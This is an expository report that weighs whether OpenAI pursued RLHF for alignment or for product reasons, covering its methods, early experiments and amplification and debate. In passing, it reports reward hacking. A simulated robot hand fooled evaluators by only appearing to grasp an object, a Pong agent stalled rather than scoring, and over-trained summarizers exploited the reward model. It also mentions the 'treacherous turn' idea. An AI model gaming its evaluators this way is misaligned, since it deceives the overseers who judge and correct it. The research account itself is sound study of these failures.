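# OpenAI's reasons for investing in RLHF: alignment research or product development

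## RLHF, OpenAI and what would show a motive

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, developed the modern form of RLHF from 2017 onward, at first with researchers at the rival laboratory DeepMind. They called it alignment research, meaning work meant to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly.

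RLHF also became part of a product. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented InstructGPT, a family of models trained with RLHF, both as a result of the company's alignment research and as the new default on its paid service for software developers. Because the two descriptions are compatible, it is hard to establish why OpenAI put staff and computing power into the method.

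### How the method works

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, is a base model, which means it has learned only to predict the next piece of text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said that if someone asks such a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce an account of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random web page.

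Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Paid labelers write good answers to many prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes weaknesses in this method. The training objective treats an invented fact much like a harmless choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to copy the poor examples along with the good ones.

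Next, the fine-tuned model produces several replies to the Moon prompt, and a labeler compares two of them and marks the better one. One might be the lecture on relativity, and the other might be the reply InstructGPT actually gave, which began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

These choices train the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives answer y to prompt x. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

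loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the child's version 2.0 and the lecture 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model gave the labeler's choice an 82 percent chance and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores had been reversed, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would have changed the model much more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took this rule from a 1952 statistical model and compared it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds that one beats the other. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss.

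In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_RL is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, and π_SFT is the probability under the supervised model it started from. If training has made an answer twenty times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β set at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the model from settling on a single stock reply. It also keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since a high score for very different text may mean little.

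The reward model also saves human labor. Christiano and colleagues thought that having a person score everything a system does in training would take far too much labor. With a reward model, their systems learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from human feedback on less than 1 percent of the systems' interactions.

### Alignment and capabilities

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. OpenAI (2019) separated this work from safety and policy when it divided its staff of about 100 into three areas. It defined safety as keeping AI systems "aligned with human values". Paul Christiano, who led the team behind much of the RLHF work, gave a narrower account of alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021). He called an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do, regardless of how well it succeeds.

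By that definition, the Moon example is a case of alignment. GPT-3's original training data included plenty about the Moon landing, and further training directed what it had learned toward the question. A customer would see a model that can do something it could not do last month. OpenAI's 2022 description fell between these two views. The company said RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out through careful wording, and that RLHF used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of the original training.

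The Effective Altruism Forum post *Alignment and capabilities* illustrates the overlap with a chess program. Its programmers intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is both closer to their intentions and more capable. One commenter listed advances that add capability without improving alignment, such as cheaper chips and better optimization algorithms, and pointed out that a highly competent system could still have no honesty or kindness. The original poster disagreed about chips, arguing that more computing power is largely why GPT-4 gives people what they ask for more often than GPT-3 did. That answer works only if alignment means satisfactory output. On Christiano's definition, a system that gave satisfactory output for the wrong reasons would not be aligned.

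Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that research can be classified by its effects. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) gave the example of RLHF, which makes language models both more obedient and better at completing tasks. He proposed classifying research by its approach instead, on a scale from work on average performance to work on rare, worst-case failures or a model's internal reasoning, and he placed RLHF in between. This report defines its categories by what the work is *meant* to do, so putting RLHF in one of them already assumes a motive and can't be used as evidence for it.

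### From nonprofit to paid service

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion pledged by donors. The first RLHF experiments date from this period, when OpenAI had no commercial product.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a capped-profit arm because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI still described its work as developing new technology, "not commercial products". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote in the announcement by OpenAI (2019) that a product was the obvious way to cover costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI planned to license technology instead.

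Eleven months later, OpenAI's focus had changed. It opened its API, a paid service through which outside developers could use GPT-3. It said it was selling a product because revenue would fund its mission and real use would teach it how to deploy AI safely (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI changed its corporate form again in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

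### Whose motive

Researchers have their own reasons for choosing a problem, and a team has a shared purpose that it writes into its plans and papers. The leadership's reasons for giving the team staff and computers may differ from that purpose. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that executives controlled staffing and resources, while researchers largely chose the particular directions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, both reviewed a draft. A note of March 2026 under the post, evidently by Hilton, withdraws many of the post's opinions and warns of misleading statements by OpenAI's leaders. The note does not specifically mention this division of labor, which is ordinary for a research company.

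Evidence about motives at one level of an organization may be worthless at another. Hilton's rough count in 2022 was 100 researchers on capabilities and 30 on alignment. Those numbers are evidence of what the leadership valued, but not of why any of the 30 took the job.

One project can thus go ahead for several reasons at once. A researcher may fear what advanced AI will do, the team may need a working method to build more ambitious ones on, and an executive may see a way to make GPT-3 sell. Each could truthfully describe a different purpose for RLHF. An executive may also have had both safety and commercial reasons, either of which would have been enough to fund RLHF. In that case, there is no fact about which was the real reason, but it remains an open question how the executive acted once the two favored different decisions.

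### Evidence that discriminates

A fact helps settle which motive was the main one only if it is much more likely under one than the other. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, on the simplifying assumption that the main motive was either alignment or the product. Each row is calculated separately, starting from a 50 percent chance of each motive.

| Fact | Probability if the motive was alignment | Probability if the motive was the product | Reader's belief in the product motive afterward |
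|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF was useful to customers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 51% |
| OpenAI called it alignment research | 0.95 | 0.70 | 42% |
| The team spent a year on tasks no customer had asked for | 0.60 | 0.10 | 14% |

The first result is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent, so the reader has learned almost nothing. A method that gets a model to do what people ask is likely to be useful to them, whatever its inventors intended. The label changes the estimate only a little more, since a company with a product to sell also has reason to call it safe, but the year of work that could not be sold changes it a lot.

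In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) raised a similar difficulty as an accusation. He found very little in OpenAI's RLHF papers that a far-sighted person who cared only about advancing capabilities would have done differently. If he is right, the papers do not establish either an alignment motive or a capabilities motive, because someone with either motive could have done much the same work.

Five tests can help show why OpenAI invested in RLHF, and one is timing. The 2017 experiments came three years before the API, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, so they cannot have begun in order to please customers. The API's launch announcement in June 2020 listed learning from human feedback among the ways to improve a model's performance, so timing cannot rule out a commercial motive for work that began later. An early date also does not rule out an interest in capabilities, which a laboratory can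 have before it has customers. Christiano and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by saying that training on goals that are hard to specify would widen the reach of reinforcement learning and help with concerns about misaligned objectives.

The choice of tasks is better evidence of the team's motive. A team building a product would train on customers' requests, while a team preparing to supervise stronger AI would look for tasks where human judgment is indispensable or begins to fail. Some tasks suit both purposes. Stiennon and colleagues had their models summarize Reddit posts because they thought summary quality was hard to measure without human judges, but businesses also want summaries.

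OpenAI's choices when alignment and product aims conflicted are better evidence of its leaders' motives, because they show what the company was willing to delay, weaken or leave unsold. RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some academic language tasks, a loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax", and a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones. Efforts to lower the tax are harder to interpret. OpenAI reasoned that people are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make models worse at tasks they care about, which could be a reason to lower the tax for the sake of either safety or sales.

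Another test of motive is whether a cheaper commercial method existed. Supervised fine-tuning alone needs no comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning. If it would have satisfied customers nearly as well, OpenAI must have had a reason other than customers for the extra expense. If RLHF was far better, commercial reasons are enough to explain its adoption, and the test doesn't show whether OpenAI had other motives. The test depends on the gap that people at OpenAI expected when they committed the resources, which may differ from later measurements.

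The fifth test is what OpenAI funded once the aims of alignment and product development could be separated. The obvious candidate is scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. If OpenAI's leaders backed RLHF for the sake of alignment, they should have kept funding such work even when it did little for the current product. The aims still overlap, however, because Ngo expects scalable oversight to supply training data for more capable models. Later funding also reflects what the leaders wanted at that time, and they may have wanted different things in 2017.

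### Weighing what people said

Statements written at the time are usually better evidence than later recollections. Nobody writing in 2020 could have adjusted a statement to fit ChatGPT's success or the quarrels that followed, but people looking back can honestly misremember their reasons in light of both. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that year that "longer-term concerns" about misaligned AI had motivated their methods "in part". That wording leaves room for other reasons, but they stated the concern before InstructGPT reached customers.

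OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) states more directly that InstructGPT was "not originally motivated by commercial considerations" and was aimed at long-term alignment problems. Leike was one of the writers and in a position to know. But this was a recollection, published five weeks after OpenAI made the models its default. The post also argued that safety research has commercial benefits and ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. The word "originally" limits the claim to why the project began, so it doesn't rule out later commercial motives.

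Early statements were also written for particular audiences, such as customers and recruits for a launch announcement or reviewers for a paper's introduction. A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. Ngo admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, which is good evidence of his own motives. But he joined in 2021, after the API had opened, and he writes to hold the earlier researchers to account, so his view of their motives needs support from the records they left.

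## Human feedback as a step toward supervising stronger AI, 2015–2018

In 2015 and early 2016, before he worked at OpenAI, Paul Christiano described RLHF and his reasons for wanting it on his AI control blog. "AI control" was his name at the time for roughly what he later called alignment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant. Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017.

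### The argument before OpenAI

In 2023 Christiano set out the views behind this work, which he said he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely. People often can't tell what an action will lead to. A system might also behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone to stop it, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. But many of the remedies he could think of also involved training a system on expensive human evaluations, so he thought someone had to get the simple version working first.

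An engineer might need a week to check a bridge design proposed by an AI system. Several assistants might be added to catch what the engineer misses, but each evaluation would then require even more work. Somebody might try this if training takes a few hundred evaluations, but nobody will if it takes a million.

The early posts support most of this account. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano imagined training a system to answer questions. If it learned by imitating human answers, it would have to answer as a person would, even where it could do better or should admit ignorance. People could score its answers instead, but they would have to keep scoring new ones as the system learned and its answers changed. He suggested training an "evaluator" to predict the human ratings and using it to train the system, with both learning in parallel. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, he replaced ratings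 with choices between two outputs, because he often had no sense of how good an option was on its own. Between them, the two posts describe the reward model that OpenAI later built.

Christiano thought cheaper feedback would help with AI control because more human involvement in training was generally preferable, several of the approaches he favored needed a lot of it, and its cost was already holding back experiments. In another early post, he warned that capable systems "may find unintended ways to cause the user to express approval", so he foresaw that the simple version could fail. He still wanted to try it because someone could code it at once and the attempt would show a lot about its long-term prospects.

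These posts are good evidence of his own motives, because he had no employer with a stake in the method. They also show that he never treated safety and usefulness as separate goals. A system that answers questions and holds conversations is close to what OpenAI eventually sold, and some of his objections to imitation were about performance. He intended the topic to appeal to researchers with no interest in control, and hoped it would be a "point of alignment between existing AI research and research on AI control".

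### The 2017 experiments

Other researchers had trained systems on human preferences before, but on much smaller problems. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use such preferences in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In an Atari game, the reward is normally the score. To leave human feedback as the only guidance, they hid the score and removed cues such as an episode ending when a simulated robot fell over, since the robot could have learned from the ending alone that falling was bad.

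Those people were mostly contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose the better one. Contractors judged whole clips, but the system needed a reward at every moment, so the reward model scored each moment and added up the scores to get a total for each clip. The gap between the two totals set the odds that a contractor would choose one clip over the other, as in the Moon example. If the totals are 3 and 1, the first clip has an 88 percent chance of being chosen. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the figure to 84 percent. Without that allowance, one careless click on an obvious pair would have had too much influence on the reward model.

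The researchers sent new clips to the contractors while the system was still learning. They trained three reward models and picked the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
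| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most games, often below training on the real score |
| Backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in the game *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Kept level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

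Each task in the first two rows took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On a few tasks, human feedback beat the built-in reward. *Enduro* rewards overtaking, which a system acting at random rarely manages, but the contractors also gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead. In *Qbert*, the system trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

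The tasks in the last three rows were closer to the purpose of the work, because no ready-made reward existed for them. The researchers supplied these comparisons themselves. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and that it produced a less elegant flip than under an hour of comparisons had. This practical advantage would matter to anyone who builds robots, and also to anyone who worries that people will give powerful systems badly written goals.

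Two of the failures bear on Christiano's argument. In one, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, but the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image to help people judge depth. This was the problem Christiano had predicted, in a form simple enough for a person to notice and fix. Visual cues like these wouldn't help an evaluator judge a bridge design they didn't understand.

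The other failure appeared when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), called this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what people wanted. The reward model had overestimated the reward in situations that no person had judged. People therefore had to keep giving feedback during training, which made the cost of feedback more important.

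Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage. They concluded that a reward model cuts the human feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand, and that further savings would soon stop mattering because computing already cost about as much as labor. The cost estimate directly answered a common objection. Christiano recalled in 2023 that before this project most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical and so took no interest in its deeper problems.

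### Why people did the comparing

Christiano originally considered using a program instead of human evaluators. It would have read the hidden score and selected whichever clip earned more. By his account, Dario Amodei, who was his manager and later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling.

Simulated preferences would have been mostly enough to answer the technical question. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up that added examples of human play, used them because they allow faster experiments. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had run both simulated and human comparisons. On most Atari games, the contractors' choices worked about as well as the same number of simulated choices or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40 percent fewer simulated choices. The contractors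 made mistakes and disagreed with one another, so including them let the researchers show that the method could withstand ordinary human error, which they would otherwise have had to assume.

The evidence that Amodei gave this advice is Christiano's recollection six years later. The published experiments fit it, and so does Christiano's stated aim for the project, to persuade other researchers that the approach was practical and get them working on its flaws. But a laboratory that simply wanted an impressive demonstration would have made the same choice. The advice is therefore better evidence of the audience Amodei had in mind than of what he wanted to convince it of.

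### Amplification and debate

Christiano recalled that a first attempt to apply RLHF to language models, in mid-2017, had not looked promising enough to scale up. He still planned to do so in the first half of 2018, and to have an early version of iterated amplification around the end of that year. He later judged both dates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

Iterated amplification is a way to supervise an AI system on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge alone. For example, a city official might be rating an AI system's plan for a new rail line. The official breaks the job into smaller questions about passenger numbers, costs and soil, gives each to a copy of the current system, and combines the answers into a rating. Training on that rating improves the system slightly, and copies of the improved system help with the next round. If the method works, the official and the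 copies together are always slightly more capable than the system they are training.

In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In a 2018 podcast interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. A second system looks for a flaw and explains it, and the first replies. The judge only has to decide which system won. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was the lead author of the debate proposal, with Christiano and Amodei as co-authors. Christiano's main doubt was whether debates favor the true answer or merely the one that is easier to defend.

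Both methods change who or what produces the judgment, then train a system on it, as RLHF does. A judge can't sit through every debate that training requires, just as a contractor can't watch every second of *Enduro*, so a model has to learn to predict the judge's verdicts.

The 2018 interview is the best check on Christiano's 2023 recollection, because he gave it while doing the work and before OpenAI had anything to sell. He said he had come to AI by asking what could permanently change the course of civilization, and he feared that people would hand decisions over to machines with different goals. He described his job at OpenAI as working out which capabilities aligned AI would need in five, ten or twenty years and what to do about them now. He began his explanation of amplification with a team that evaluates an action, and the evaluation then serves as the reward. He later gave the same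 reasoning for RLHF, with the same successor methods.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei started from the limits of the earlier method. Having people demonstrate a task or judge performance, they wrote, fails when the task is too complicated to evaluate directly. At DeepMind, Leike and others proposed a research program for getting AI systems to follow their users' intentions, based on learning a reward from a user's feedback, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

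When OpenAI announced RLHF in June 2017, it called the method "one step towards building safe AI systems" and presented it as typical of its safety team's work. It also said it would continue to collaborate with DeepMind on long-term AI safety. Neither company's announcement mentioned amplification or debate. The announcements show that the team presented RLHF as safety research from the start, but the evidence that it was meant as groundwork for something more ambitious comes from the earlier blog posts and the later papers and interview.

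### The dispute over the abstract

The 2017 paper's abstract mentions neither safety nor alignment. It opens with what reinforcement learning systems need in order to "interact usefully with real-world environments", then says that the method makes human oversight cheap enough to apply to the most advanced systems of the day. A critic of the researchers who went on to found Anthropic quotes this opening as evidence that they were doing capabilities research, arguing that it emphasizes getting AI systems to perform useful tasks cheaply. The critic describes the critique as a case for one side, but the quotation represents the paper fairly, since its conclusion also calls the work a step toward practical applications.

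The abstract may leave out long-term danger because of how machine-learning papers are written. An abstract has to tell reviewers what problem the method solves and how well it performs, and in 2017 few reviewers would have counted a distant danger as a problem. Christiano said in 2018 that the growing discussion of safety had left some people in the field "a little bit annoyed", and that a typical conference had only a few papers aimed explicitly at getting AI to do what people want. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" does mention misaligned objectives in its introduction, and its last sentence before the acknowledgments expresses the hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

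Convention can't fully explain why the 2017 abstract doesn't mention safety, though. Amodei and Christiano had co-written a 2016 paper with "AI safety" in its title, and the abstract of their 2018 paper on amplification mentions misaligned behavior. The simplest explanation is that they wanted readers who didn't care about safety to adopt the method, as Christiano had hoped in his blog. In that case the abstract reflects whom they were addressing and is little evidence of why they did the research.

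The language about cost is also compatible with an alignment motive. Christiano argued in the 2018 interview that competition pushes developers toward whatever kind of AI works best, whether or not it shares human values. Developers could agree to hold back, or technical progress could remove the trade-off. In his early writing, he had aimed for a system that could do any task people knew how to automate, in a way its operator would approve of, for not much more than the ordinary cost. If human oversight is expensive, a company will train its systems on something easy to count, such as profits or clicks. Someone who holds this theory therefore has to make oversight cheap, as does a company that wants to save money. The savings are still worth pursuing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind algorithm that reduces the amount of human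 feedback RLHF needs.

OpenAI had no product in 2017, and it developed the method with a competitor and published the details. These facts count against a commercial motive, but they don't show that the aim was alignment. Researchers who simply wanted more capable AI might have done the same, since laboratories commonly published such work at the time. Hiding the Atari score suggests that the aim wasn't to win at Atari, but it doesn't establish an alignment motive either, because anybody who wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a score would have had reason to do it.

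The work before and after the paper is the strongest evidence against the view that OpenAI invested in RLHF to make AI more capable. Before joining OpenAI, Christiano had explained why AI control needed efficient feedback. After the experiments succeeded, he and his colleagues began studying how to supervise systems that people could not check. Their own systems were playing *Pong* at the time, so this research had little immediate use for improving capabilities.

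This is evidence that Christiano and the safety team pursued RLHF for alignment reasons, but it doesn't show that RLHF was a good choice by Christiano's own standard. In an undated funding document, *AI alignment topics*, he asked for work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". The 2017 paper doesn't argue that RLHF would do this, and it expresses a hope of extending "the reach of machine learning more broadly", which suggests that RLHF might advance AI in general at least as much as alignment.

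The leadership's motives in this period are much harder to infer. Executives let a safety team hire, collaborate with DeepMind and publish under OpenAI's name, which is some evidence that they valued the work. But an Atari run cost about $60, and the project used almost none of the laboratory's resources apart from salaries. An executive could therefore have approved it out of concern about advanced AI, curiosity about a new technique, or a wish to keep Amodei and Christiano on staff.

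## RLHF on language models and the reasons for scaling them, 2018–2020

Moving from Atari to language eventually made RLHF a much bigger expense for OpenAI's leaders to approve, but the first attempt was modest. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who later created the first GPT, helped Christiano with an unpromising prototype. It used LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time and easily loses track of much earlier text.

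Irving had more conviction about language. By Christiano's account, he wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, which requires AI systems that can argue in words. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team worked in parallel with the people building GPT-2, the successor to Radford's model, and had to build much of its own infrastructure. It published its 2020 results as OpenAI's Reflection team, which Irving had led, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024). When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over.

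One early member was Daniel Ziegler, who had dropped out of a doctorate at Stanford. About four months after joining OpenAI, he told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that the safety team planned to use human demonstrations and feedback to steer the training of powerful AI systems, and that it was now applying the idea to natural language. The podcast was for people considering careers in AI safety, so he had a reason to stress safety. His job search is better evidence of his motives, because his other offer came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment and had no products.

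### Summaries that copied

The team published its first results in September 2019, six months after OpenAI set up its capped-profit arm and nine months before OpenAI had a product to sell. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and trained it further on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. The other two involved summarizing Reddit posts and news articles.

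Labelers picked the best of four outputs instead of the better of two, so that the time they spent reading a long article yielded more information. The reward model turned its four scores into probabilities:

P(output b is best) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the labeler has a 61 percent chance of choosing the first output. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to the one for the Moon answers.

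For the book passages, 5,000 choices were enough. Labelers preferred the new continuations to those of the original GPT-2 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description, and training on 20,000 choices did no better. Summaries took 60,000 choices, and the results were odd:

| RLHF summary compared with | Labelers preferred RLHF, Reddit posts | Labelers preferred RLHF, news articles |
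|---|---|---|
| Summary by a supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Summary written by a person | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labelers liked the RLHF summaries far more than human-written ones, but slightly less than the unchanged opening of the article. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news, though it was good at skipping greetings and other preamble.

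Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. Accuracy can't explain why the labelers also preferred copied text to human summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers who wanted to work fast were checking whether a summary copied the text, which is much faster than judging whether it is good. On Reddit posts, labelers agreed with one another 46 percent of the time but with a researcher only 38 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

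Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify a small bias like this. For a fixed reward model, perfect training would give each output a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where ρ is the probability under the original model and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The researchers scaled the scores so that one point was one standard deviation, and for news articles they set β at 0.1. Suppose two summaries are equally likely before training, and the reward model gives the one with more copying a single extra point. Perfect training would make that summary e^10 times as likely as the other, or about 22,000 times. Real training stops short of this, but it pushes in the same direction.

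In one run, a programming bug caused a worse failure by reversing the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model sought low scores while still writing natural English. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever text it started from. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop an assembly line.

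The 2019 result had little commercial value, because labelers preferred three sentences copied from the article to the RLHF model's summaries. This doesn't show why the researchers did the work, since they had hoped for a better result. Their stated purpose is more informative. They wrote that human reward learning for language mattered "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, supervised training doesn't correct the mistakes a model makes when generating its own text, which they thought would be a particular problem in long dialogues. On the safety side, amplification and debate require people and machines to talk to each other, and they doubted that language models were ready for full versions of those methods.

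OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), in which the same eight people announced the same work, repeated both reasons but named only one motivation, which was to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans", which they thought essential for learning about human values. Somebody planning a chatbot could also have made the paper's remark about dialogue, but a chatbot does not require amplification or debate, which Irving and Christiano had been working on before the language experiments succeeded.

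### Small models that beat large ones

For the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues focused on the labelers. The 2019 team had collected judgments continuously while the model trained, often within about 30 minutes, which left little time to catch careless work. The new team collected them in large batches instead. According to OpenAI's announcement, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed the incentive to hurry. It also answered their questions in a shared chat room and in one-on-one video calls. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

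The team trained on Reddit posts and kept news articles for testing, because the first few sentences of a news story already make a decent summary. It collected about 65,000 comparisons and used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

Labelers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time. For a supervised model about ten times larger, with 12 billion parameters, the figure was 43 percent. For the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, it was 70 percent, or 65 percent after correcting for the labelers' preference for longer summaries. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all of its human feedback was on summaries of Reddit posts.

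Too much training still ruined the summaries. In a test with an earlier reward model, they improved at first, then got worse while their predicted scores kept rising. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to start gymnastics, the over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Anyone can see that this summary is bad, but Christiano was worried about tasks on which nobody would notice such a failure.

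This result is the first real evidence on whether OpenAI had a cheaper commercial alternative to RLHF. RLHF looked cheaper than using a larger model, and OpenAI's announcement called the procedure "more cost-effective than simply scaling up" for producing high-quality models on specific tasks. A company that had to pay to run its models for every customer would have been interested in a small model that could beat one ten times its size.

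The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is much less clear. The supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The RLHF models also learned from thousands of hours of paid human judgments, and the team never tested what a supervised model could do if contractors spent similar effort writing excellent examples. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this gap and attributed it to the cost of collecting data. In September 2020, OpenAI knew that RLHF could outperform a larger model on one task, but not whether it could outperform supervised training on high-quality examples. Reinforcement learning also took a lot of compute. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model required about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

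The paper's introduction describes the methods as motivated "in part" by long-term concerns, while a later passage on the work's social effects describes the research as "primarily motivated" by the benefits of aligning algorithms with their designers' preferences. These statements are consistent if alignment includes present-day problems, such as the later passage's example of YouTube recommendations that promote clickbait. But a designer may simply prefer a better product, so a primary motive of alignment in this sense doesn't rule out commercial usefulness.

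OpenAI introduced its summarization project as part of its work on safety and said that its short-term aim was to see whether human feedback could "improve performance on useful tasks". It next wanted to train models on questions that would take a person a lot of research to check, with other AI tools helping the evaluators. That plan follows from Christiano's earlier writing about supervising stronger systems, and it was not needed to use the summarization result in a product.

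### Amodei's claim about scaling

In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, which the company published more than four years after GPT-2, Amodei said of OpenAI's large language models that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". If he was right, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were themselves investments in RLHF, and OpenAI spent many times more on alignment than the safety team's own experiments cost.

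Amodei said something similar in 2019, when he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model that people could give feedback to, one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". According to Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which quotes the remark, Amodei wanted to take human feedback beyond simulated backflips, and Radford's first GPT made language look like a good way to do it but was too limited. Radford gathered a larger and more varied dataset, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of bigger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Hao was well placed to report this because she was one of the few journalists to get inside the company, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*.

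The 2019 remark predates both Anthropic and any commercial use of RLHF, so Amodei can't have invented the connection later. It is also consistent with the failed prototype of 2017 and the 2019 paper's doubt about whether language models were ready for amplification and debate. The 2020 experiments by Stiennon and colleagues confirmed that size helps. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 for doubling the amount of human feedback.

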